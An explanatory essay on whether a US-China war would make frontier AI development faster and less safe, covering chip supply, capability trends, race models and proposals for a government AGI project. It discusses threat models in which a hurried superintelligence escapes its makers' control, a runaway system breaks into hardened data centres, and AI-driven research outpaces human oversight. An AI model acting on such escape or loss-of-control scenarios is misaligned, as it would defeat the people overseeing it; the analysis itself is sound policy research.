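# How a Great-Power War Would Change the Pace and Safety of AI Development

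## Frontier AI, its safety rules and what a great-power war would change

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. At the end of 2026, private companies do most of this work. The leading ones are in the United States and China, and they operate under company policies, voluntary outside testing and a few new laws. A war between those two countries, or between other great powers, could change who directs the companies, how fast their models improve, how carefully anyone tests them and how much the public learns about them. Such a war is far from certain, but it could affect how advanced AI arrives even if humanity recovered well from the destruction, and advanced AI may matter a great deal for the long-run future.

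### Who builds frontier AI, and what it takes

Five American developers had the most computing power in 2025 and 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, lists them in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). China's field is wider and less settled. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American champions with "a rotating cast of dozens" in China.

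The best public American models are a few months ahead of the best Chinese ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on a common index as of December 3, 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 368 points. The best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. An Anthropic model had reached that level 93 days earlier. The comparison excludes models that companies in either country have not released.

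The gap in hardware is much wider. Frontier models run on specialized AI chips, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the American share of the computing power added since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share, including chips made in China, at about 10%. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but many are smuggled in. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips (in Nvidia H100 equivalents) through the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of all the computing power in China.

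Developers in both countries depend on a fragile supply chain with few suppliers. TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the fast memory used in them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chip circuits. Taiwan is also the issue most likely to turn the rivalry between the United States and China into a war, so fighting could begin where most of these chips are made.

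AI chips also need a lot of electricity. A single chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, and by late 2025 AI data centers had a capacity of tens of gigawatts, which Epoch AI compares to the peak demand of New York State. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing power from cloud companies. Epoch AI calculates that five large American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A government that wanted to direct frontier AI would therefore have to deal with the owners of the data centers as well as the labs.

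Researchers are the remaining input, and they develop better algorithms that get more out of the same chips. Analysts therefore often speak of "effective compute", which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. AI models now do a growing part of this research.

### How capable the models are

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which the model should succeed half the time. The horizon therefore describes how hard the task is, not how long a model can work unattended. It doubled every four months in METR's original measurements, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant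 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer for its November 2026 update, and that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

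Models perform worse where nobody can check the answer automatically. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations from METR's benchmark with AI companies' internal data. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI recorded in its own work and 41 times what Google did. Both findings are consistent with METR's own caveats. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and it warns that models do worse on messier work, which a general staff or a weapons laboratory would have plenty of.

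The models are also speeding up their own development, at least at one company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR examined internal data at Anthropic and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI doing research. Outsiders cannot check this closely because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

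### The safety norms of peacetime

Safety norms are the laws, company policies and habits that govern testing, release, monitoring and the halting of dangerous work. Company safety frameworks are the oldest of these. In them, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others name dangerous capabilities in advance and promise certain safeguards once a model has them. Anthropic, for instance, sells one underlying model in two forms. Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, is available to everyone, while Mythos is available only to vetted organisations. Government institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models by agreement with the companies. So do outside groups like METR, which has piloted risk assessments with five AI companies. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires the makers of the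 most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but it does not apply to purely military systems. California's SB 53, adopted in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

Much of this depends on the companies' consent. They wrote their own safety frameworks and can change them, and most outside testers see only what a company agrees to show them.

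### What counts as a great-power war

A great-power war is direct, sustained fighting between states with global interests and the strength to defend them. The United States and China are the obvious pair today, and most lists of great powers also include Russia and India.

A great-power war is different from a rivalry short of war, however bitter, and from a regional war. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly during the Cold War, yet the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to more than 64,000 in 1986, according to *Great power conflict* by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a regional war. It has killed or wounded an estimated one million people, but Russia is the only great power whose army is fighting in it. The war has affected Russia's factories and laboratories, while those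 in the United States and China, where the frontier models come from, have carried on largely as before.

Forecasters do not always define great-power war the same way. The forecasting site Metaculus counted a war between any two of the ten largest military spenders, and occupied territory with at least 250 casualties could be enough. That threshold is low enough that a border clash between China and India might meet it without affecting frontier AI. The wars that matter most here are long and large enough for governments to reorganize their economies around them.

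### Ownership, military aims and speed

A wartime government "taking over" AI could mean several things, including nationalization and militarization. Nationalization means that the state takes ownership or operating control of a company or its assets, as Britain did in 1947 with its coal mines, which went on supplying homes, railways and power stations. Militarization means that military aims come to decide what a company builds, tests and deploys, whoever owns it. Lockheed Martin, the American arms maker, belongs to private shareholders, but its main customers are armed forces. A government could in principle own an AI lab and let it work slowly and carefully, or leave the lab in private hands and fill its schedule with weapons contracts.

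Many of the more realistic possibilities are forms of soft nationalization, in which the state directs private AI companies through contracts, orders, security rules and funding without owning them. There has already been a mild example in peacetime, when Anthropic pulled earlier Fable and Mythos models because of government directives, without any change in ownership. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions the withdrawal in passing.

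The pace of AI development is how fast the capabilities of frontier models improve, which is different from deployment, or how fast people put existing models to use. When Anthropic recently expanded the programs through which vetted organisations get Mythos, more people gained access to a powerful model, but the model was no more capable. The doubling of progress that METR estimated at the same company is a change of pace. An army could install today's models in every headquarters within a year without bringing the next generation closer. It might even delay that generation if the chips running its models would otherwise have trained new ones.

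### Why longtermists care

Longtermists hold that the interests of future generations should strongly influence what people do now. They worry most about existential catastrophes, which would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Judged by deaths alone, past wars have fallen far short of that. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, and Genghis Khan's conquests perhaps 9.5%.

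A war could kill no larger a share of the population than those did and still have lasting effects. Stephen Clare, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article, points out that most of the world was autocratic before the Second World War, and that the Allied victory was followed by a wave of democratization and the creation of international institutions with liberal values. If very powerful AI arrives this century, it could help whoever is ahead entrench their values and institutions for a long time. A war that settled who was ahead, or that led developers to take more risks with safety, would then matter far beyond its casualties. Longtermists call such a war an existential risk factor, meaning that it raises the chance of an existential catastrophe even if it doesn't cause one directly.

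Clare puts the chance of some kind of great-power war before 2050 at about one in three. About two such wars have broken out per century over the past 500 years, or 2% a year. If that rate stayed constant, the chance of at least one war in 80 years would be 1 − 0.98^80, or about 80%, so the peace since 1945 had only a 20% chance of lasting this long. This is weak evidence that the danger has fallen, since one-in-five events are common. Using a base rate adjusted for that possibility, Clare earlier estimated a 22% chance of a conflict on the scale of a world war by 2050. The one-in-three estimate also includes smaller great-power wars.

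Clare also estimates a 0.05% to 2% chance that war will directly cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. The evidence for this estimate is even thinner. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a statistical model to battle deaths in wars since 1816. Under this model, any given war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of ending in human extinction, so fifty wars in a hundred years would carry a total risk of about 1.5%. Clare finds this too high, because it extrapolates from the data to a war more than 100 times the size of the Second World War. Adding up rough guesses for each type of weapon gives only about 0.025%. Clare settles on 0.025% to 1% for an extinction-level war, then doubles both figures to allow for wars that do lasting damage without killing everyone.

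Clare presents both figures as personal judgments, calling the second a "best guess" and admitting serious weaknesses in the estimates behind it. The top of the range is forty times the bottom.

The second figure counts only catastrophes that the war directly causes, which leaves out most of what a war might do through AI. Clare notes separately that a war could wreck international coordination and so make it more likely that someone deploys a catastrophically dangerous AI system by accident. This indirect route could be as important as the direct one. If, for illustration, a great-power war raised the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point, a one-in-three chance of war would add about a third of a percentage point to the total risk, well inside Clare's range for the direct effects. Nobody has measured the real effect, which might be five points, zero, or negative if wartime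 governments turned out to be more careful than competing companies.

### Compared with what?

Whether the number is positive or negative depends on what one compares the war with. The proper comparison is with the race that would otherwise continue. In that race, the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles about every nine months, the best public American model has a Chinese rival about three months behind it, and a company withholds evidence about its own acceleration for fear of helping competitors. An ideal in which developers take as long as they need and governments share what they know is a poor baseline, because both wartime and peacetime development would look terrible beside it. The number should include only what war would change, for better or worse, and not the haste and secrecy that already exist.

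The peacetime AI race keeps changing, so a war in 2028 would interrupt a quite different race than a war in 2045 would. Great-power wars also seldom start without warning. Tension between rivals can make governments neglect safety years before a war, and may do so even if war never comes. Some of the harm people attribute to a war may therefore come from the rivalry that preceded it.

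## The case that war would make AI development more reckless

The best-known versions of this case come from longtermists, and most of them start from great-power rivalry in general rather than from AI. Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford, explained his reasoning in episode #72 of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He measures a risk factor by asking how much lower the total risk would be without it. He thinks that removing great-power war would cut existential risk over the next century by about a tenth, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. Ord puts the total risk at one in six, so the reduction would be about 1.7 percentage points.

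AI makes up more than half of Ord's total. He sees a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than themselves this century and, if they do, a one-in-five chance that they lose control of their future, which comes to 10%. A risk factor does the most harm when it raises a risk that is already large. If the threat of war makes an AI catastrophe even a tenth more likely, it adds about one percentage point to the total, far more than Ord's estimate for all natural disasters combined. Ord later wrote that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had left the nuclear situation much worse than anyone anticipated when he was writing *The Precipice*, the source of these estimates.

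The philosopher William MacAskill goes further in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), attributing "most of the risk we face" to hot or cold wars between great powers. Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*, written for philanthropic donors, examines that claim. It argues that competition drives governments to race for military superiority, grow paranoid about their rivals and build secretive bureaucracies, and that each of these may raise existential risk. Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report*, which Clare researched, traces five pathways from tension to catastrophe: failed cooperation against other dangers, technological disaster, nuclear war, totalitarian lock-in, and a war followed by a second disaster. It attributes most of the risk to failed cooperation and emerging technologies such as advanced AI, neither of which requires open fighting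 to cause a catastrophe.

These estimates are weaker evidence about the effects of war than they seem. Ord counts the Cold War as a possible example of a great-power war, and his button removes the threat of war along with the fighting. MacAskill explicitly includes cold wars. Both estimates therefore combine the effects of existing rivalry with whatever a shooting war would add. The agreement between estimates is also weak evidence, because Founders Pledge calibrated its model against the few others available.

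### Five premises

For AI in particular, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. War makes a lead in AI more valuable, and a rival's lead more frightening.
2. The state therefore takes charge of frontier AI, or at least directs it.
3. Whoever is in charge buys speed with testing.
4. Secrecy shuts out the people who would have objected.
5. These habits are in place when someone builds the most dangerous systems.

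If all five hold, people will build those systems faster, with less testing and fewer critics, than they would have in peacetime.

The argument can hold even if some of these claims are false. The claim about the value of a lead does not depend on the others, but the claims about state control and testing both depend on it, because a government that saw no military value in AI would have little reason to seize the labs or hurry them. The claim about testing does not depend on state control, since a private company with a war contract can cut corners as well as a ministry can. Secrecy is mostly independent of the rest, because governments at war hide their weapons programs even when they are in no hurry. The claim about timing depends on how fast AI advances and when a war breaks out, so facts about wartime governments cannot settle it. For the argument to hold, then, the claim about timing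 must be true, and either haste or secrecy must do real damage.

**The value of a lead.** Some American leaders already talk as if a lead in AI would be decisive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It also cites a 2024 recommendation by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission for a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence, AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Such proposals reflect a military fear that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building a missile shield that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could thwart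 these schemes, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Even if he is right, leaders who fear losing their deterrent could still treat the lead as decisive.

War might change China's behavior most. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, today's race is partly one-sided, and a war that convinced Beijing to race would add a second determined competitor because of the war itself rather than the rivalry that preceded it.

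**Speed at the expense of testing.** In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a framework from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer's capability frontier is the most capable AI it has built so far, and its safety range is the most capable AI it could build safely. Development is safe while the frontier stays within the range. Safety research extends the range, and capability restraint holds the frontier back. A race weakens that restraint because a developer that pauses may lose.

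They also argue that faster progress would reduce safety at every level of capability, even if nobody skipped a test. Developers use their current models for safety research. If progress doubles in speed, each generation of models is current for half as long, so developers get half as much safety work from it before a more dangerous generation replaces it. This reasoning assumes that the monthly effort on safety stays the same. A government could offset the loss by doubling the computing power used for safety. The argument therefore depends partly on the prediction that a wartime government will spend the extra money on capabilities.

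*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some behavioral evidence too. Players in a game chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind leaned more toward the unsafe option. Their taste for risk did not explain the pattern by itself. A game is weak evidence about how military leaders would act, but the finding suggests that in a war, the side with the worse AI might be more reckless. This fits Rendall and colleagues' worry that handing nuclear launch decisions to machines may appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

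Wartime secrecy would exclude most of the outsiders who now test models, as well as the researchers at rival companies who read published results. Staff inside a project may see the same dangers, but they would have fewer people to tell. This seems the hardest to deny of the premises about wartime conduct, though the damage would depend on how much the outsiders were achieving before the war.

A war can affect how soon superintelligence arrives, and the conditions under which people build it, only if the war comes first. Clare puts the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at one in three, which is about 1.5% a year if spread evenly, or about 7% over any five years. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, AI researchers gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, which would leave plenty of time for a war to come first. Estimates have shortened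 a great deal since. If the dangerous systems arrive by 2031, Clare's figures imply a better than 90% chance that they arrive in peacetime, however tense. Short timelines therefore weaken the case about war, but not the case about rivalry.

A hurried AI system can cause a disaster without any motives of its own, and the usual model of the race assumes only that accidents become more likely as precautions shrink. Scientific American's *‘Longtermism’ Movement Misses the Importance of War* accuses MacAskill of falling for hype, on the grounds that there are no signs of machines becoming self-motivated soon, if ever, but that objection does not rule out such accidents.

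### The race to the precipice

That model comes from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

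A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. A team with e = 0 does not care which team wins safely, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader picks safety level s, the other team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − d. The best it can do is to go just under that line, which gives it a payoff of about s − d. If it stays back, the leader wins, and the payoff is s(1 − e). The laggard will undercut the leader when

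s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e.

So the leader can afford a safety level of d/e and no more, up to the maximum of 1:

s = min(1, d/e).

Armstrong and colleagues state the same result for the top team, with Δ for the lead.

Take a lead of 0.3. At an enmity of 0.3, the leader can be completely safe. At 0.6 its safety level falls to 0.5, and at 1 it falls to 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. The leader's safety level for other leads is:

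| Lead (d) | e = 0.3 | e = 0.6 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |

War can change both enmity and the lead, and the chance of disaster depends only on the ratio of lead to enmity. Suppose enmity is 0.6 before the war and 1 during it. If the lead stays at 0.3, which is a move to the right along a row, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 70%. This is the reckless war of the five premises. If the leader's enemy loses its chip supply and the lead doubles to 0.6, the chance of disaster falls to 40%, lower than before the war. A lead of 0.5 would leave it at 50%. If the war hurts the leader more and cuts the lead to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

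Hatred also has a limited effect. Armstrong and colleagues set aside enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory, but in the two-team case even these don't make everything worse. A leader whose safety level s is no higher than its lead d cannot lose, even to a rival that takes no precautions, so it never has to set s below d. With a big enough lead, it can be careful however much its rival hates it.

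The recklessness in this model is a collective failure. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) calculates a team's expected payoff before anyone knows who is ahead. With two teams and an enmity of 1, that payoff is half the expected level of safety, so both teams would gain if both were more careful. But neither can safely be more careful alone. An enforceable agreement would solve the problem, and war destroys most of the means of making one.

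### Does the model fit a war?

The model's most important assumption is that safety always slows a team down. Going from total safety to none adds exactly 1 to a team's score, so a lead of 0.3 equals 30% of what a team would gain by dropping every precaution. If dropping all precautions saved a year, the American lead of about three months would count as 0.25, and the race would be dangerous. If it saved only one month, the lead would count as 3, and the leader would have no reason to cut any precautions. Armstrong and colleagues conclude more generally that the risk falls as capability matters more relative to skimping on safety. Some precautions may even save time, as when testing catches a fault that would have ruined a long training run.

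In the model, every team also knows exactly how dangerous its choices are. Real developers have to estimate the danger, and a wartime government has reasons to underestimate it. By the same reasoning as before, if both teams believe the chance of disaster is half what it really is, the leader's safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.3 when its lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.6. Teams that overestimated the danger would be more careful than the model predicts.

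The model assumes that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. That assumption fits a superintelligence that escapes all control, but not a faulty system that cripples the army using it. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead models a race in which only the unsafe player suffers the setback. Racing is less dangerous in this case than when the damage spreads to everybody, because the laggard may prefer to wait for the leader to fail. If the leader's failure left the laggard unharmed, with prospects worth 0.5, then at a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1 the leader could maintain a safety level of about 0.53 rather than 0.3.

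The models disagree about secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information about capabilities increases the danger. For two teams with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows its own or the other's capability, and 67% if both teams know both. But a state at war generally has a good idea of its own capability and a poor idea of the enemy's, and their formula also gives 67% for that case. At an enmity of 0.5, the chance is 56% with this one-sided knowledge and 42% with full openness. In this example, secrecy therefore doesn't reduce the danger between bitter enemies, and increases it between milder ones.

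More recent models have competitors make choices throughout the race rather than just once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at each moment how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. In one equilibrium, which the paper calls pacing, the firm that is behind always races, while the leader advances a certain distance past the threshold, then pauses until either the threshold or its rival catches up. This is much more hopeful than a race to the bottom, but nonstop racing by both firms can also be an equilibrium, and under some conditions it is the only one when both start level with the threshold. A higher hazard, faster progress on safety and more patience all favor pacing.

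War would work against at least the last of these. A government that may lose next month has little reason to value what happens in ten years. According to the survey of earlier work in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities also make pacing harder to sustain, presumably because a leader that cannot see its rival's progress doesn't know when it is safe to pause. AI is especially easy to hide. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count it like planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. The dynamic models seem the better guide on this question if the war is long, because a long war gives both sides many chances to slow down or speed up.

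Other models look at deals between the competitors. In *The IAEA Solution*, the lagging country agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can enforce itself, but when technological dominance is very valuable, it works only if the gap between the countries is within certain limits. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) argues that two self-interested countries might prefer a moratorium on superintelligence. Its measure of the winner's advantage, W, plays the same role as enmity, since the loser of a safe race receives 1 − W. Both results depend on the prize being modest or the outcome being uncertain. War raises the value of the prize, and two governments seem unlikely to trade discoveries while they are fighting each other.

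Together, the models support the claim that war encourages haste, but only if the war does not greatly widen the leader's advantage. They can't show how large the effect would be, because there is no way to measure enmity or convert months of lead into units of safety.

### Clare's doubts

Clare, who has done as much as anyone to set out the pathways from war to catastrophe, is unsure how much they matter and acknowledges in the 80,000 Hours article that little research has addressed the question. Founders Pledge's report on technology competition also describes the size of the effects, and the direction of some, as uncertain.

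One reason for doubt is that frightened governments also build defenses. Clare thinks that tension could speed up defensive technology as well as weapons, and that defenses built against an enemy might also limit accidents. If they prevented more harm than the extra weapons caused, a tenser world could be safer. For AI, the obvious example is computer security. A country that hardened its power grid and data centers against enemy hackers would also make them harder for a runaway AI system to break into. This would help much less against a faulty AI system that the army had installed behind those defenses and given access.

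## The case that wartime state control could make AI safer, or change little

A frightened government might also make AI safer by taking control of its development. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known argument for this in *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the United States will have some kind of government project to build artificial general intelligence. He thinks soft nationalization is more likely than outright nationalization, with the labs merging more or less voluntarily and working with the cloud companies and the government through defense contracts or a joint venture.

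### What a government project could add

Aschenbrenner's first reason is security. He thinks no private company can stop a determined Chinese effort to steal a model's weights, the trained parameters that amount to a complete copy of it. A thief could run the model without safeguards, so even a careful lab's precautions would not protect anyone. He believes only a state can vet and monitor researchers strictly enough and guard data centers against physical attack.

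Aschenbrenner also wants a proper chain of command. If superintelligence is the world's most powerful weapon, leaving it to private labs would give control of it to a few chief executives, some of whom might be able to overthrow the government. Elected governments already control armies, under restraints from courts, legislatures and officers who refuse illegal orders. He writes that the AI labs' special governance arrangements "collapsed the first time they were tested". Even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, so Aschenbrenner would have the Senate confirm the new project's key officials to avoid repeating that.

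His third reason, the most relevant to haste, is that a single project could "spend some of our lead" by delaying a training run or moving much of its computing power to research on controlling its models, which competing companies find hard to do.

If the leading American lab is one month ahead of the next American lab and three months ahead of the best Chinese one, it can pause for only a month before a rival catches up. Merging the American labs would extend that to three months. Pooling chips and researchers might widen the lead further, and better security would stop Chinese labs from closing it by theft. But the remaining rival would be the one the merged project fears most, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team with a given lead takes fewer safety precautions when enmity between the teams is greater.

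The present American lead of about three months is also small by Aschenbrenner's standard. He considers a two-year lead healthy, and writes that with a two-month lead "we have no margin at all for safety". If the project took the six-month pause he imagines, it would end up three months behind. A merger would therefore need to widen the lead a great deal before the project could give up much of it for safety. A war might widen the lead by cutting off China's chips, or it might slow everyone down, but the merger would not cause either effect.

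Aschenbrenner himself isn't confident that a government project would be competent. He recalls that Washington gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for early atomic research and then ignored a British report on the bomb for months. His main claim is that a government project will happen, whether or not it turns out well. He also doesn't extend his hopes to wartime, writing that "all bets are off" if the last stage of the AI race coincides with a world war.

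Aschenbrenner's argument therefore supports a project that starts early, in peacetime, with a comfortable lead. He thinks a government would need a couple of years to secure the labs and build a working organization, and no such project has started. Dubach reports in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that, as of May 2026, most of the technical forecasts examined had come true or were on course, but the labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the government had not used its emergency industrial powers for such a project. If the government starts the project only because of a war, it will step in late, which Aschenbrenner expects to be far more chaotic than starting early.

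### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept his premises that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. They argue that China would then have to treat an American project as a threat to its existence. China might attack data centers or chip plants before the project finished, using hackers or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited.

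They see three ways the United States could avoid this danger. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, though that is unlikely given how much electricity, construction and staff it needs. Or China might hold back because it expects to win the race itself, but then the race must be close, which leaves no margin for safety work. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, because a lead large enough to allow time for safety work may also be large enough to provoke an attack.

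Better security has a similar drawback. A rival may be content to keep pace by stealing the research, but if security prevents that, it has more reason to bomb the sites where the research is done. Concentrating the work in a few guarded places also makes it an easier target.

Katzke and Futerman's next objection is that the winning country could lose control of its own AI. To beat every other country's armies and AI systems at once, the system would probably have to improve extremely fast, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. If control failed, a system able to defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat those of its makers. Their last objection is that even an obedient superintelligence would give whoever commanded it a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, so what Aschenbrenner calls a sane chain of command could make a coup much easier.

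War would change how much each of these objections matters. Once a war had begun, a project could no longer start it, but could make it worse if a nuclear power began striking data centers on another's home territory. Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, lists three ways to avert attacks on AI projects: protect them, threaten retaliation, or reassure the rival, for example with transparency or shared technology. Reassurance would be very hard in wartime. The dangers of lost control and concentrated power would remain and probably grow, since Katzke and Futerman attribute both partly to haste, and concentrated power partly to secrecy as well.

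Their alternative is for both countries to hold back and verify that the other is doing the same. They call this situation a trust dilemma, because each country prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. For example, each country might get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's table mistakenly swaps the last two numbers, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did.) If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so a country should hold back whenever *p* is above one in nine.

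War would raise that low threshold. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, because the fighting would continue, each country would need to believe the other was more likely than not to hold back. If it were worth 2, no amount of trust would be enough. And neither army is likely to let enemy inspectors into its data centers. Katzke and Futerman's remedy therefore depends on peace almost as much as Aschenbrenner's does.

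### Seven safety features

A government that builds a single AGI project could include safeguards in it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven, drawing on interviews with experts, but takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea. According to the paper, one advantage of centralization is that the project could set a single standard for when to stop, without worrying that a less careful company would profit from ignoring it.

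The first two columns below describe the proposal. The third is a rough judgment of how each feature would fare in a great-power war.

| Feature | What it involves | Prospects in war |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Staff report dangerous capabilities to leaders and have protected ways to dissent | Good for urgent warnings, poor for dissent |
| Pause protocols | Any technical employee can stop a training run; longer pauses need senior approval | Good for an hour, poor for months |
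| Board oversight | Civilian experts have legal power to block training or internal use of a model | Poor, unless Congress acts beforehand |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety work; another estimates the chance of catastrophe | Fair |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts separate from the builders track rivals and plan for crises | Good |
| Verification project | Engineers develop ways to check compliance with AI treaties | Poor until peace talks |
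| Automated research plan | Leaders limit the authority of AI researchers and how far they speed up the work | Poor |

Wartime leaders want urgent warnings as much as anyone. The emergency channel is modeled on CRITIC, a Cold War system that in its first year cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A short pause also causes little disruption. Hastings-Woodhouse compares it to the cord that any worker at a Toyota factory can pull to stop the production line.

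But a government that feared defeat would be unlikely to accept the long pauses that the proposal could require. Before moving a model to its next stage, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that going ahead is safe, and win a supermajority vote of the board. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody may be able to write a watertight safety case for very advanced models before it becomes possible to train them, so following the rules would delay AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse also warns that, even without a war, fear of being overtaken could lead a project to tolerate some risk of catastrophe when test results are inconclusive.

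A government at war would probably drop the limits on automated research early, because a country losing the race would want the faster progress those limits prevent. If AI systems doing research sped up progress thirtyfold, people might need thirty times as many hours to oversee each month's work, so the proposal would set a hard cap on the speed-up.

The board might last longer if Congress gave it powers before the war. In 1945 the committee advising the president on atomic energy had a panel of four physicists, but they were not full members and their recommendations were not binding. Hastings-Woodhouse instead wants experts to make up the board and have veto power.

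In wartime, the geopolitics division might do more for safety than any of the formal brakes. Several Manhattan Project scientists later came to believe that inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the work less cautious. Analysts who did not answer to the builders would have less reason to exaggerate the enemy's progress, and a government that learned its enemy was far behind would be under less pressure to hurry.

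### Armies want weapons that work

A wartime government may also have selfish reasons to be careful. Armed forces want systems they can trust and control, because a weapon that breaks down or fires on its own side can get their own troops killed. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, describes this incentive in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He notes that military equipment is often more robust than its commercial equivalent, even when that makes it bigger, heavier or harder to use.

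The political scientist Michael Horowitz writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that militaries are often conservative about integrating new capabilities, and that a country confident its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike has less reason to take dangerous risks with AI. Armed forces also have long experience with autonomy. About 40 of them have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, Horowitz says in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. And troops can decline to use what they don't trust, as an article in War on the Rocks points out. Even a commander who cares only about getting AI into service quickly therefore has a reason to test it.

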